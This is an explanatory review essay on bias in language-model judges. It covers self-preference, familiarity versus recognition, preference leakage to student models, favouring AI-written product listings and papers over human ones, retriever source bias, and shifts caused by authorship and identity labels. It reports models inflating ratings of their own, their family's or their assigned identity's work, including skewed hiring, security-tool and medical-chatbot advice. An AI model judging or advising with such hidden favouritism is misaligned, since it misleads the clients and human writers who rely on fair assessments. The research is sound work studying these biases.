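Suppose a model has read "The" and the text continues "results were encouraging". If it gives those three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the last word were instead "heartening", with a probability of 1/64, the product would fall to 1/512 and the perplexity would double to 8, although the sentence would mean the same.

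A model's own text is usually low in perplexity because the model wrote it by choosing words that it considered probable. When model p reads text by writer q, the expected logarithm of the perplexity is

H(q) + D(q‖p)

where H(q) is how unpredictable the writer's choices are even to the writer, and D(q‖p) is the extra surprise that arises because the reader's probabilities differ from the writer's. D is never negative, and it is zero when a model reads its own text under the conditions in which it wrote it. This gives a model's own text an advantage, but not a guaranteed one. If another writer's prose is very predictable, H(q) may be low enough to make it more familiar to the model than the model's own text.

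In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested whether this explains self-preference, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models. GPT-4 showed the strongest bias of the eight judges. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other model's reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time.

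The researchers could calculate perplexity for six of the judges, all open models. They grouped pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity and counted how often each judge chose the first reply. Most of the six tended to choose the more familiar, lower-perplexity reply, and four did so more strongly than human readers. At a given difference in perplexity, those four treated their own text about the same as other models' text. Later Llama models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

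This is fairly direct evidence for familiarity, but most of it comes from models that showed little self-preference. The analysis leaves out GPT-4, the most biased judge, because developers such as OpenAI did not disclose the probabilities needed for the calculation. Of the six models it includes, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B showed much self-preference. High perplexity also goes with low quality to some extent, since garbled text is both bad and unexpected. The comparison with human readers accounts for this only if people notice the same faults as the models.

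Wataoka and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4's preference seems to depend on more than wording. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings. People preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own. The researchers suggest that an advanced model may reward answers that follow the policies it was trained to follow. Such answers would also be familiar to the model, but the familiarity might be a by-product of the policy.

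*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* offers evidence against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then judged their own and one another's selections. The selections were distinctive: a simple classifier could identify which model had made them 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. If judges favoured what was familiar, they should have favoured their own selections. But after controls, and excluding two judges that mostly used two neighbouring scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

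I think this counts against a preference for familiar ideas more than against a preference for familiar wording. The models wrote none of the sentences, and the researchers shuffled their order, so perplexity could have had little effect. The result doesn't support the recognition explanation much either, because the judges may have been unable to recognise their selections. Labelling a selection as the judge's own did raise its score, even when the label was false, but that shows how a model responds to being told who the author is.

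### Shared training

Recognition alone would give a judge no reason to favour text it did not write. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour their "students", smaller models trained on the judge's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge contests between the students.

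Their score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the rates both judges give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The researchers calculate the same percentage for Gemini's student and average the two results. With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

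The effect weakened as judge and teacher became less closely related.

| Relation between the judge and the model that produced the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The producer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges do not seem to have recognised their students. They correctly identified a student's answers between 30% and 53% of the time, which is around chance or worse. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of their origin. When another model rewrote the answers to remove the style but keep the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Li and colleagues therefore show that a judge can favour a style it helped to create without being able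 to identify where it came from. Training on a judge's answers should also make a student's prose more predictable to that judge, so the result is consistent with the familiarity explanation too.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured familiarity and family preference together. The judges came from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and compared answers from those same families, but no judge scored its own output. Counting both presentation orders, the experiment produced 9,312 judgments.

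Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. The more obvious measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi look neutral, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst. With the answers held fixed, Gemma's received 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from the other three, a difference of 8.4 points. The differences were 7.6 points for both Yi and Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. Controlling for the verdicts of two human annotators did not reduce the effect. It may even be an underestimate, because judges reversed their choice on 55% of pairs when the order changed, and the researchers counted each reversal as a tie.

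Text from a judge's own family was much more predictable to it. The judge gave each token an average probability of about 1/2 when the answer came from its own family and 1/4 when it came from another (perplexities of about 2 and 4). With quality, length and style controlled for, belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's odds of support by about 35%. When the researchers also controlled for the likelihood the judge assigned to each answer, the increase fell to about 12%. The coefficient dropped by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but was still statistically significant.

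These results don't establish that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Awuni and colleagues note that coefficients in this kind of model can change for technical reasons when a variable is added, and that something else, such as a shared standard of quality, might make text both more predictable and more highly rated. They also measured likelihood over only the first 400 characters of each answer, so part of the remaining effect could be familiarity that the measure missed.

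### Unfamiliar text of one's own

The best way to separate the explanations would be to have the judge compare its own text, chosen to be unfamiliar to it, with an equally good but familiar text by another writer. If recognition drives the bias, the judge should choose its own text, provided that it can recognise it. If familiarity drives the bias, it should choose the other text. Using a familiar text by an unrelated writer would also help to separate familiarity from other effects of shared training.

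None of these studies makes that comparison cleanly. *Style, Not Self* removed each text's style, which took away both its familiarity and the clues to its author. The closest attempt is *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in which judges decided whether programs met requirements that a computer could check. The study divides how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures by how often it passes those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

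For nine open models, the researchers looked at the quarter of outputs most familiar to each judge. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio within that quarter should have been close to 1. It was 1.48 for computer code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for following instructions. Something besides perplexity therefore seems to affect judgments of code, although outputs within the same quarter can still differ in familiarity. The researchers could not make a reliable comparison for unfamiliar outputs because too few of the judges' own outputs were unfamiliar to them.

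The same study has the best recent evidence for the recognition explanation. When a judge identified a program as its own, the ratio was 1.88, and when it didn't, the ratio was 0.72. But the problem that Davidson and colleagues found applies here too. If judges tend to claim work as their own when they think it is good, a judge that overlooks a program's fault will both claim the program and pass it. The gap was also much smaller for medical answers (1.01 against 0.78) and instructions (1.16 against 1.09).

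The family results in that study are hard to explain by recognition alone. GPT-OSS-120B was about six times as likely to pass its own faulty code as faulty code from unrelated models, but about nine times as likely to pass faulty code from its relative, GPT-5. This may be partly because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which the study found harder to spot.

The evidence favours familiarity over recognition as the explanation for self-preference, with moderate confidence. Judges favour text from models in their own family and from models trained on their outputs, even though they did not write it. The likelihood a judge assigns to the text statistically accounts for much of the family effect. Shared training probably explains why a judge finds other models' text familiar, and it may also give models common standards and blind spots that perplexity does not capture. Recognition could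 still contribute for some judges, especially on code. A firmer answer would need an experiment that varies how predictable a text is while keeping its quality fixed, and that includes the leading closed models, which are missing from the main perplexity studies.

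## Choosing AI-written descriptions over human-written ones

If models like text that resembles their own, they should prefer AI-written text, even another model's, to human-written text. The best-known test of this is by Laurito and colleagues, who ran three experiments, including one on products.

Laurito and colleagues borrowed their design from research on job discrimination. In a Swedish study, economists sent employers identical applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names, so any difference in the replies had to come from the name. Laurito and colleagues replaced the employer with a language model and varied the prose style instead of the name. Each product, paper or film had one description written by a person and one written by a model. The analogy isn't perfect, because changing a name leaves the rest of an application the same, while rewriting a description can also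 change the information in it.

The study tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model wrote a description of every item. Each then chose between the human description and each model's version in turn, with every pair shown in both orders. This gave 25 combinations of writer and chooser for each kind of item.

The writing models worked from different material in each experiment. For the 109 products, they had only the title and feature list. For 100 scientific papers, they had the full text without its abstract, plus a word limit, because without one their abstracts were two or three times as long as the human ones. For 250 films, they had only the title and year, so they wrote the plot from memory, while the human version came from Wikipedia. The choosers then picked a product to recommend, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy.

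Research assistants made the same choices for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who had written what.

| Items | Writer | People choosing the AI version | Models choosing the AI version | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
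| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

All five models chose GPT-4's product listings over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people usually chose the human-written ones.

The evidence of bias is weaker for abstracts than for products, because models chose the AI versions less often and people chose them more often. Academics put a lot of work into their abstracts and follow a fairly fixed form, so the two versions probably differ less than two shop listings do. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, which suggests that those abstracts may have been better. Laurito and colleagues noted that style is also a fairer basis for judging papers than products. In the 2024 version of the study, they called the evidence of discrimination inconclusive for papers.

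The percentages were probably also calculated in slightly different ways. People could answer that they had no preference, and the 2024 version counted those answers in the total. If the published percentages do the same, excluding those answers would raise the human figures by a few points. That would barely affect a gap of 53 points, but it would remove a sizable part of a gap of 11.

### Discrimination or good judgment?

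Laurito and colleagues argue that the models' preference is a form of discrimination because the models were choosing between goods, not texts. Style would be relevant to judging which listing is better written. But a model that uses it to decide which product to buy is either treating the prose as evidence that the product is better, which the researchers regard as bad reasoning, or simply favouring goods that come with that kind of prose, which they regard as a failure to do the task. By discrimination they mean a consequential pattern of choices that correlates with who the candidates are but not with anything relevant to the choice. It doesn't require hostility or even knowledge of who wrote the text.

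They presume this but accept that evidence could overturn it, and they test it mainly by comparing the models' choices with those of human judges. How often people choose the AI version plausibly limits how much of the models' preference could be explained by real signs of quality in the prose. The comparison also distinguishes a bias peculiar to models from an appeal that AI prose has for all readers.

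Six judges for each kind of item are few to base a ceiling on, and other studies show how much the result depends on who the judges are. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 expert writers and 131 lay readers compare trained writers' and models' imitations of acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts alone, the experts preferred the human version 82.7% of the time, but the lay readers preferred the AI version. In advertising, which is closer to shop listings, *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that AI-written ads beat human ones even after a 21.2-point deduction for readers' dislike of ads they identify as AI-made.

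If ordinary shoppers chose GPT-4's listings 60% of the time instead of 36%, the gap between people and the five models would shrink from 41–59 points to 17–35 points. But a shift of that size would eliminate the gaps for abstracts and films, so I would treat only the product result as solid.

Another objection is that AI text may convey more information. This objection is weak for products, because the models got their facts from the human listing and knew little else about the product. They could arrange those facts more clearly or embellish them. The objection is stronger for abstracts, where a model with the full paper could mention a finding that the human abstract left out. It is strongest for films, because a summary written from memory may cover more of the plot than the Wikipedia version, though it may also get the plot wrong.

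Because both listings were for the same product, the models could not have preferred one for product merits that people missed. Choosing the better-written listing is a poor rule once any seller can get good prose from a model in seconds. It may have helped buyers on average in real markets when good prose took effort, since careful sellers tend to write careful listings.

Since the products were identical, the models' preference did no harm to their clients in this experiment, but it would hurt sellers who write their own listings. The experiment also can't show how much worse a product would have to be before the models stopped recommending it. A model might use style only to choose between equally good products.

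Human prose can carry traces of the writer's class, nationality or first language, which AI prose mostly lacks. Laurito and colleagues think the models' preference probably comes partly from ordinary social prejudice against such traces and partly from something specific to AI prose. Their data cannot separate the two, so the experiment does not show that the models are biased against human writing as such.

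In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal that published the study, the computer scientist Zekai Yu (2025) raises several of these doubts. Yu points out that nobody told the models who had written the descriptions, so they may favour superficial features of style, which Yu calls "style-based overfitting", without being biased towards any group. In their reply, Kulveit and colleagues accept that the result could be described this way, as a "halo effect" in which a preference for the prose carries over to the product, but they answer that this is still faulty reasoning and harms the same people.

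I think both sides are right. A seller who loses a sale to an AI-written listing is no better off if the cause was style. But the distinction affects who can escape the bias, because learning to write like a model would work only if the bias is against human style rather than against humans.

Yu also suspects that some of the human texts were written by amateurs, and suggests adding texts by known experts. Kulveit and colleagues respond that online sellers often hire professionals to write their listings. This doesn't show that professionals wrote these 109 listings, so Yu's suggestion still stands. Yu finally asks whether to correct the models or give everyone access to them, a question they leave open in their reply.

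### Five models, one taste

Because the same five models did the writing and the choosing, the data can also show whether a model likes its own prose more than AI prose in general. Dmitrij Żatuchin tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, a re-analysis from October 2026. He rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices in the original researchers' public files and fitted this model to them:

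y = μ + writer effect + chooser effect + γ · [writer = chooser] + error

y is the share of choices in which one model picked a given model's text (possibly its own) over the human text, and μ is the overall average. The writer effect is how readily the choosers as a group pick one model's text. The chooser effect is how readily one model picks AI text, whichever model wrote it. The bracket equals 1 when a model is judging its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium, or how much more readily a model picks its own text than the models as a group do.

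Suppose choosers pick AI text over human text 70% of the time on average, GPT-4's text is picked 10 points more often than average whoever is choosing, and GPT-4 picks AI text 5 points more often than the average chooser. We should then expect GPT-4 to pick its own text 85% of the time even without self-preference, so only a higher rate would suggest self-preference.

In a complete table like this one, γ equals the average of the five results in which a model judges its own descriptions minus the average of the other 20. For products, the premium was 78.8% minus 77.5%, or 1.3 points. It was −1.0 points for abstracts, 5.4 for films and 1.9 (γ = +0.019) for all three together.

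To test whether chance could explain the 1.9-point premium, Żatuchin shuffled the choosers' identities, so that Llama's choices might count as Qwen's, and recalculated the premium for each of the 120 possible arrangements. Seventeen arrangements gave a premium at least as large as the observed one, so p = 17/120, or 0.14. The upper bound on the premium is about 4 points. The test would have detected a true premium of 5 points 97% of the time, so a large premium is unlikely, but one of 2 or 3 points is still quite possible.

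An ordinary regression that treats every choice as a separate piece of evidence makes the premium look highly significant (z = 3.9). Żatuchin argues, convincingly I think, that treating the choices this way is a mistake. Results for the pairings varied about four times as much as the number of choices would predict. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, for example, it chose them 54%, 66% and 70% of the time in three runs of the same test. Averaging out that kind of variation requires testing more models rather than asking the same five more questions.

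Position bias could also have hidden a model's preference for its own listings. Llama chose its own listings about 20 points less often than it chose other models' listings, but it decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own listings by position, against 26% of the rest. Among items where its choice stayed the same when the listings swapped positions, it favoured its own by 2 points.

This test is less sensitive to self-preference than the medical study, in which models ranked one another's answers, because each AI text was compared only with a human text. A model could slightly prefer its own listing to GPT-4's and still choose both over the human one every time. Żatuchin repeated the analysis in log-odds, a scale that expands differences near 0% and 100%, and again found no significant added preference for a model's own text (p = 0.27). He could conclude little about model families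 because only two of the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, came from the same company.

Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he declares that the question bears on its business. If models all favour the same kind of description, a seller needs only one model-friendly text. Anyone can recompute his figures from the public files, so this conflict of interest worries me less than the age of the models, all of which predate 2025. But he cites newer work by Wu and colleagues on AI search engines, in which Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of the rules describing which web pages they favoured.

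The preference for AI text extends to much smaller models. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine of them compare human and AI summaries of about 100 words each, for 562 articles, and showed each pair in both orders. The judges rarely chose the human summary, even when the AI summary came from Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models in use. For most of the judges, the preference for AI summaries was strongest when the two summaries had few words and phrases in common. When the wording was similar, the judges tended to choose based on the order in which the summaries were shown. No people judged these pairs, so the AI summaries may have been better.

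Models don't prefer AI text in every setting. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 models compared unlabelled passages for how well they captured a literary style, and chose the AI version 49.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 52.3%). The human passages were translations of the French novelist Raymond Queneau, whose writing is better than a typical shop listing, so this result fits Yu's suspicion that the quality of the human writing matters. Asking about style may also have given the models a more definite criterion.

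### Search results

Search systems often choose between human and AI text before a reader or chatbot sees either. Many now use a neural retriever, a program that turns the query and each passage into a list of numbers and ranks the passages by how well their numbers match the query's. Earlier researchers found that retrievers rank AI rewrites above the human originals, a tendency they called "source bias".

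Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human passages with AI versions of the same meaning. Their measure covers the top five results, weights higher ranks more heavily, and runs from −1 (all AI text) to +1 (all human text).

Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels, which are queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant. These five favoured AI text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, although some of the differences were not significant. The other eight retrievers favoured AI text in some cases and human text in others.

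Huang and colleagues then took three retrievers that had learned without such labels and trained them on MS MARCO, a standard set of labelled queries. One, SimCSE, had favoured human text on 13 of the 14 collections. After training, it favoured AI text on 13 and showed no preference on the other. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, report a similar reversal in another retriever, Contriever. They scored the human and AI passages separately and divided the difference between the two scores by their sum, so that positive figures favour human text. Contriever's figure fell from +19.9% to −25.5% on one collection and from +17.7% to −22.6% on another.

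Huang and colleagues trace the change to the relevance labels. Passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection and use slightly more specific vocabulary. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to treat these traits as signs of relevance will favour AI text.

Researchers disagree somewhat about perplexity, but it can't explain much of the bias in search on its own. Huang and colleagues use it to measure fluency, but its correlation with the retrievers' scores was only −0.02 to −0.03. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity inside the retrievers themselves and found that it matched relevance barely better than chance.

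MS MARCO dates from 2016, long before AI text was common. A system can therefore come to favour AI text even if it generates none and its relevance labels include none. It only has to learn, from people's judgments, a pattern that AI text happens to fit. Chatbots also learn from people's ratings, and something similar might explain why they favour AI prose, but neither study tested that.

### Peer review

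Scientists now use language models to write papers and to review them, so researchers can use peer review to test for pro-AI bias outside the laboratory. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted any text above 15% as AI-assisted.

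Most of the apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, one of the conferences, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did on a ten-point scale, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, a difference of 0.38 points. Comparing reviews of the same paper reduced this difference to 0.10 points (p = 0.058). When the researchers also grouped the papers by quality, using one human review set aside for the purpose, no group showed a significant difference.

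Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. Suppose a reviewer adds half a point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 60% of AI-assisted papers and 30% of other papers are weak, AI-assisted papers gain 0.30 points on average and other papers gain 0.15. The reviewer appears to favour AI-assisted papers even though they treat all weak papers alike.

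This explanation probably accounts for most of the effect, but less certainly for all of it. Each quality group contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, and a regression across different papers still found a significant bonus of about half a point for papers of middling quality. The data rule out strong favouritism more convincingly than weak favouritism.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews on its own, and it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer that scores papers so uniformly will seem to favour whichever group people rate lower. Across all ICLR submissions, GPT-4o seemed to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.63 points more than it favoured the others, but this difference disappeared among accepted papers.

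Nobody appears to have repeated the product experiment, with human judges for comparison, on models released in 2026, so we don't know whether current models have this bias or how strong it is. The closest evidence is *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of peer review. Its revised version uses GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewers. The researchers took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and had two older DeepSeek models write a matching paper on each topic. The AI papers reported results that the models had predicted, not measured, but the researchers capped the claimed improvements at those in the matching human paper.

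All three reviewers scored the AI papers higher, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of ten. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI paper in 47% of pairs and the human paper in 19%, and rated the rest as ties. DeepSeek's reviewer did not favor DeepSeek's papers more than GPT-5.5 did, which fits a preference shared across models better than a preference for papers from the reviewer's own model family.

Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science then read 15 of the pairs without knowing who had written them. They preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3% of the time. But these were the 15 pairs on which the models had favoured the AI paper most. Some of those strong preferences were bound to be due to chance, so people would probably have favoured the AI papers less than the models did even if the models had no bias. The result shows that the models can disagree sharply with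 expert readers, but it can't be used to estimate how much they disagree on average.

In the part of the study most similar to the product experiment, Li and colleagues had a model reword human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content the same. With 40% of the text reworded, the average score of a group of papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6. No human judges scored the reworded papers, so some of the increase may reflect clearer writing rather than bias.

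## How naming the author changes the verdict

Rewording a paper can improve it, so a judge that then gives it a higher score may be right. Every comparison between human and AI prose has this problem, because the texts may differ in quality. Researchers can avoid it by changing only the authorship label on the same text. If a judge gives a story 5 out of 7 when told a person wrote it and 4 when told a model did, the story itself cannot explain the difference, and researchers don't need to know how good it is. They can also use false labels to separate the effect of the stated author from that of the real one.

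A label such as "GPT-4" carries the model's reputation as well as a claim about authorship. A judge that is unsure how good a text is might reasonably treat the author's identity as evidence of its quality, just as an editor might trust one reporter more than another. A model's preference can also reverse when the label is removed and it has only the prose to judge.

### Telling a model who it is

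Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, told models which model they were, sometimes falsely, instead of telling them who wrote a text. They then measured what the models favoured, in 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to eight models.

Most of the experiments used a word-pairing task. The model receives 16 words in mixed order, eight of them pleasant, such as "love" and "peace", and eight unpleasant, such as "war" and "failure". After each word it must write one of two names, for example GPT or Gemini. The score is the share of words the model sorts in favour of its own name. If GPT-4o gives GPT seven of the pleasant words and one of the unpleasant ones, it has sorted 14 of the 16 in GPT's favour and scores 0.875. A model with no preference scores 0.5.

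On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured themselves, with scores from 0.87 to 0.98. The preference vanished when the researchers tested GPT-4o again through the API, which programmers use to connect to the model. GPT-4o scored 0.513 against Claude and 0.527 against Gemini. The likely reason is the system prompt, a hidden instruction that on the website apparently begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. The API has no such line. Without it, GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself, and when asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

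Lehr and colleagues then supplied the missing line, either with the model's true identity or with its rival's.

| Preference measured | Score with true identity | Score with the rival's identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |
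| Llama 3.3 70B: Llama over Qwen | 0.643 | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek v3.2: DeepSeek over Mistral | 0.958 | 0.606 |

A score of 0.002 means that GPT-4o, when told that it was Gemini, gave Gemini almost every pleasant word and GPT almost every unpleasant one. When told that it was "Kingo", an invented model from an invented company, GPT-4o scored 0.001 for GPT over Kingo, which means it strongly favored Kingo. It could not have learned to favor Kingo in training. The preference extended to the models' companies and, more weakly, to their chief executives. GPT-4o favored Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman even when it identified as ChatGPT.

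A model might favour a name simply because the prompt mentions it, whatever identity the model is given. Lehr and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "You are not ChatGPT". If mention alone were the cause, that prompt should help GPT about as much as "You are ChatGPT" does, but it never helped nearly as much. With one wording, GPT-4o scored 0.418 for GPT over Gemini when told it was not ChatGPT, and 0.771 when told it was not Gemini. In two of the six tests, though, the model named in the prompt gained 0.13 and 0.16, so mention may have some effect of its own.

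The models might also have been playing a self-approving ChatGPT because the prompt seemed to ask for it, so the researchers added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". When GPT-4o had its true identity, its score against Gemini fell only from 0.943 to 0.835, and Gemini's score against GPT did not fall. The researchers then gave the models no identity and replaced the names with pronouns. GPT-4o matched "I", "me" and "myself" with pleasant words, and "they", "not me" and "other" with unpleasant ones, 99.9% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 78% of the time. Lehr and colleagues conclude that models already associate "me" with "good", and that assigning them an identity only determines who "me" refers to.

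These controls are stronger evidence against simple mention than against role-play. A model can obey both "You are ChatGPT" and "be neutral" by answering as it expects a supposedly neutral ChatGPT to answer. The pronoun test assigns no role, but its result may only reflect how people use these words. The researchers suggest that the association could come from the models' training text.

### From word lists to advice

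A bias in sorting words might not affect decisions, so Lehr and colleagues tested decisions by posing as clients and asking GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice. In one case, a marketing firm was considering a job candidate who, according to the file, admired one model and thought another was overrated. In the others, a software firm was considering a security tool and a hospital was considering a medical chatbot, and each product ran on one model rather than its competitor. The models rated the candidate, the tool's quality and the chatbot's safety on seven-point scales. When Gemini was the rival, GPT-4o's average ratings were as follows.

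| What GPT-4o rated | Assigned identity: ChatGPT | Assigned identity: Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate who praised GPT | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| Candidate who praised Gemini | 4.98 | 5.12 |
| Security tool running on GPT | 5.74 | 5.60 |
| Security tool running on Gemini | 5.62 | 5.88 |
| Medical chatbot running on GPT | 4.77 | 4.57 |
| Medical chatbot running on Gemini | 4.61 | 5.12 |

Each row gives two ratings of the same file, so only the assigned identity can explain a consistent difference between them. The largest difference was half a point, for the safety of a medical chatbot that ran on Gemini.

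In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its tests and Gemini in 8. Most of the gaps were under a quarter of a point, but the ratings varied so little that small gaps still affected which option ranked higher. If one picks a rating for each option at random, the matching option has the higher rating 65.6% of the time. When the researchers repeated six of the 12 pairings and told the models to be neutral and unbiased, the figure for those six fell only from 66.1% to 64.9%.

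The two models in these tests are old, and Lehr and colleagues chose them partly because they were easy to mislead. Four newer reasoning models, which work through a question before answering, named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials without any system prompt. The researchers did not test whether a false identity would change those models' verdicts as much.

### "Your own selection"

Labels that use real names add another problem, because some names may raise scores with every judge. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's blog posts with true labels, false labels and no labels. The "Claude" label raised scores and the "Gemini" label lowered them, whichever model had written the post. False labels moved votes by up to 50 percentage points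 and quality ratings by up to 12. Claude therefore seems to favour itself and Gemini seems to underrate itself, but both may simply rate the Claude name above the Gemini name.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, judge their own and one another's selections of ready-made story elements without showing who had made them. The judges showed practically no self-preference after controls. Before the controls, some appeared strongly biased. On a seven-point scale, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. But nearly every judge ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

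For each judge, the researchers then found 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Each pair had one of the judge's own selections and one by another model. The judge scored every selection twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model".

| Who really made the selection | Score labelled "your own selection" | Score labelled "another language model" |
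|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| A different model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labeling a selection as the judge's own or as another model's moved the average score by more than 0.4 points, while the real author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised the scores of selections labeled "own" and lowered the scores of those labeled as the other model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised only the "own" scores, GPT-5.5 lowered only the other model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, the other model's by more.

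Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals that the models had written and a separate model had reworded into a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The label seems to change what a judge expects of a proposal, usually but not always in the proposal's favor. A simple preference for its own work would not explain the lower feasibility score.

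A judge that reads the words "another language model" learns both that it did not make the selection itself and that a machine did. Either could have lowered the score, and the study cannot separate the two effects because it never labeled the selection as a human's.

### "Human-written"

*The human-authorship halo*, by Haverals and Martin, does label some passages as human-written. Its human passages come from Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plain opening version in the same 30 styles. For each style, such as sonnet or Cockney, judges read both versions and chose the one that captured the style better. Some comparisons had no labels, some had true labels and some had swapped labels, so that GPT-4's text was presented as Queneau's.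 The judges were 556 people and 13 models. In a second study, 14 models each wrote their own versions and judged all the versions.

| Judges | AI text chosen, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 models judging GPT-4's versions | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| 14 models judging one another's versions | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

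The shift is the figure for swapped labels minus the figure for true labels. It combines any attraction to the human label with any aversion to the AI label. The experiment cannot fully separate the two effects because the labels always appeared together.

All 13 models shifted towards the human label, and each shifted more than people did. The original labels were unequal because one named a famous author, Queneau, and the other was "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and then with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". The shift was about as large both times, so Queneau's fame does not explain it.

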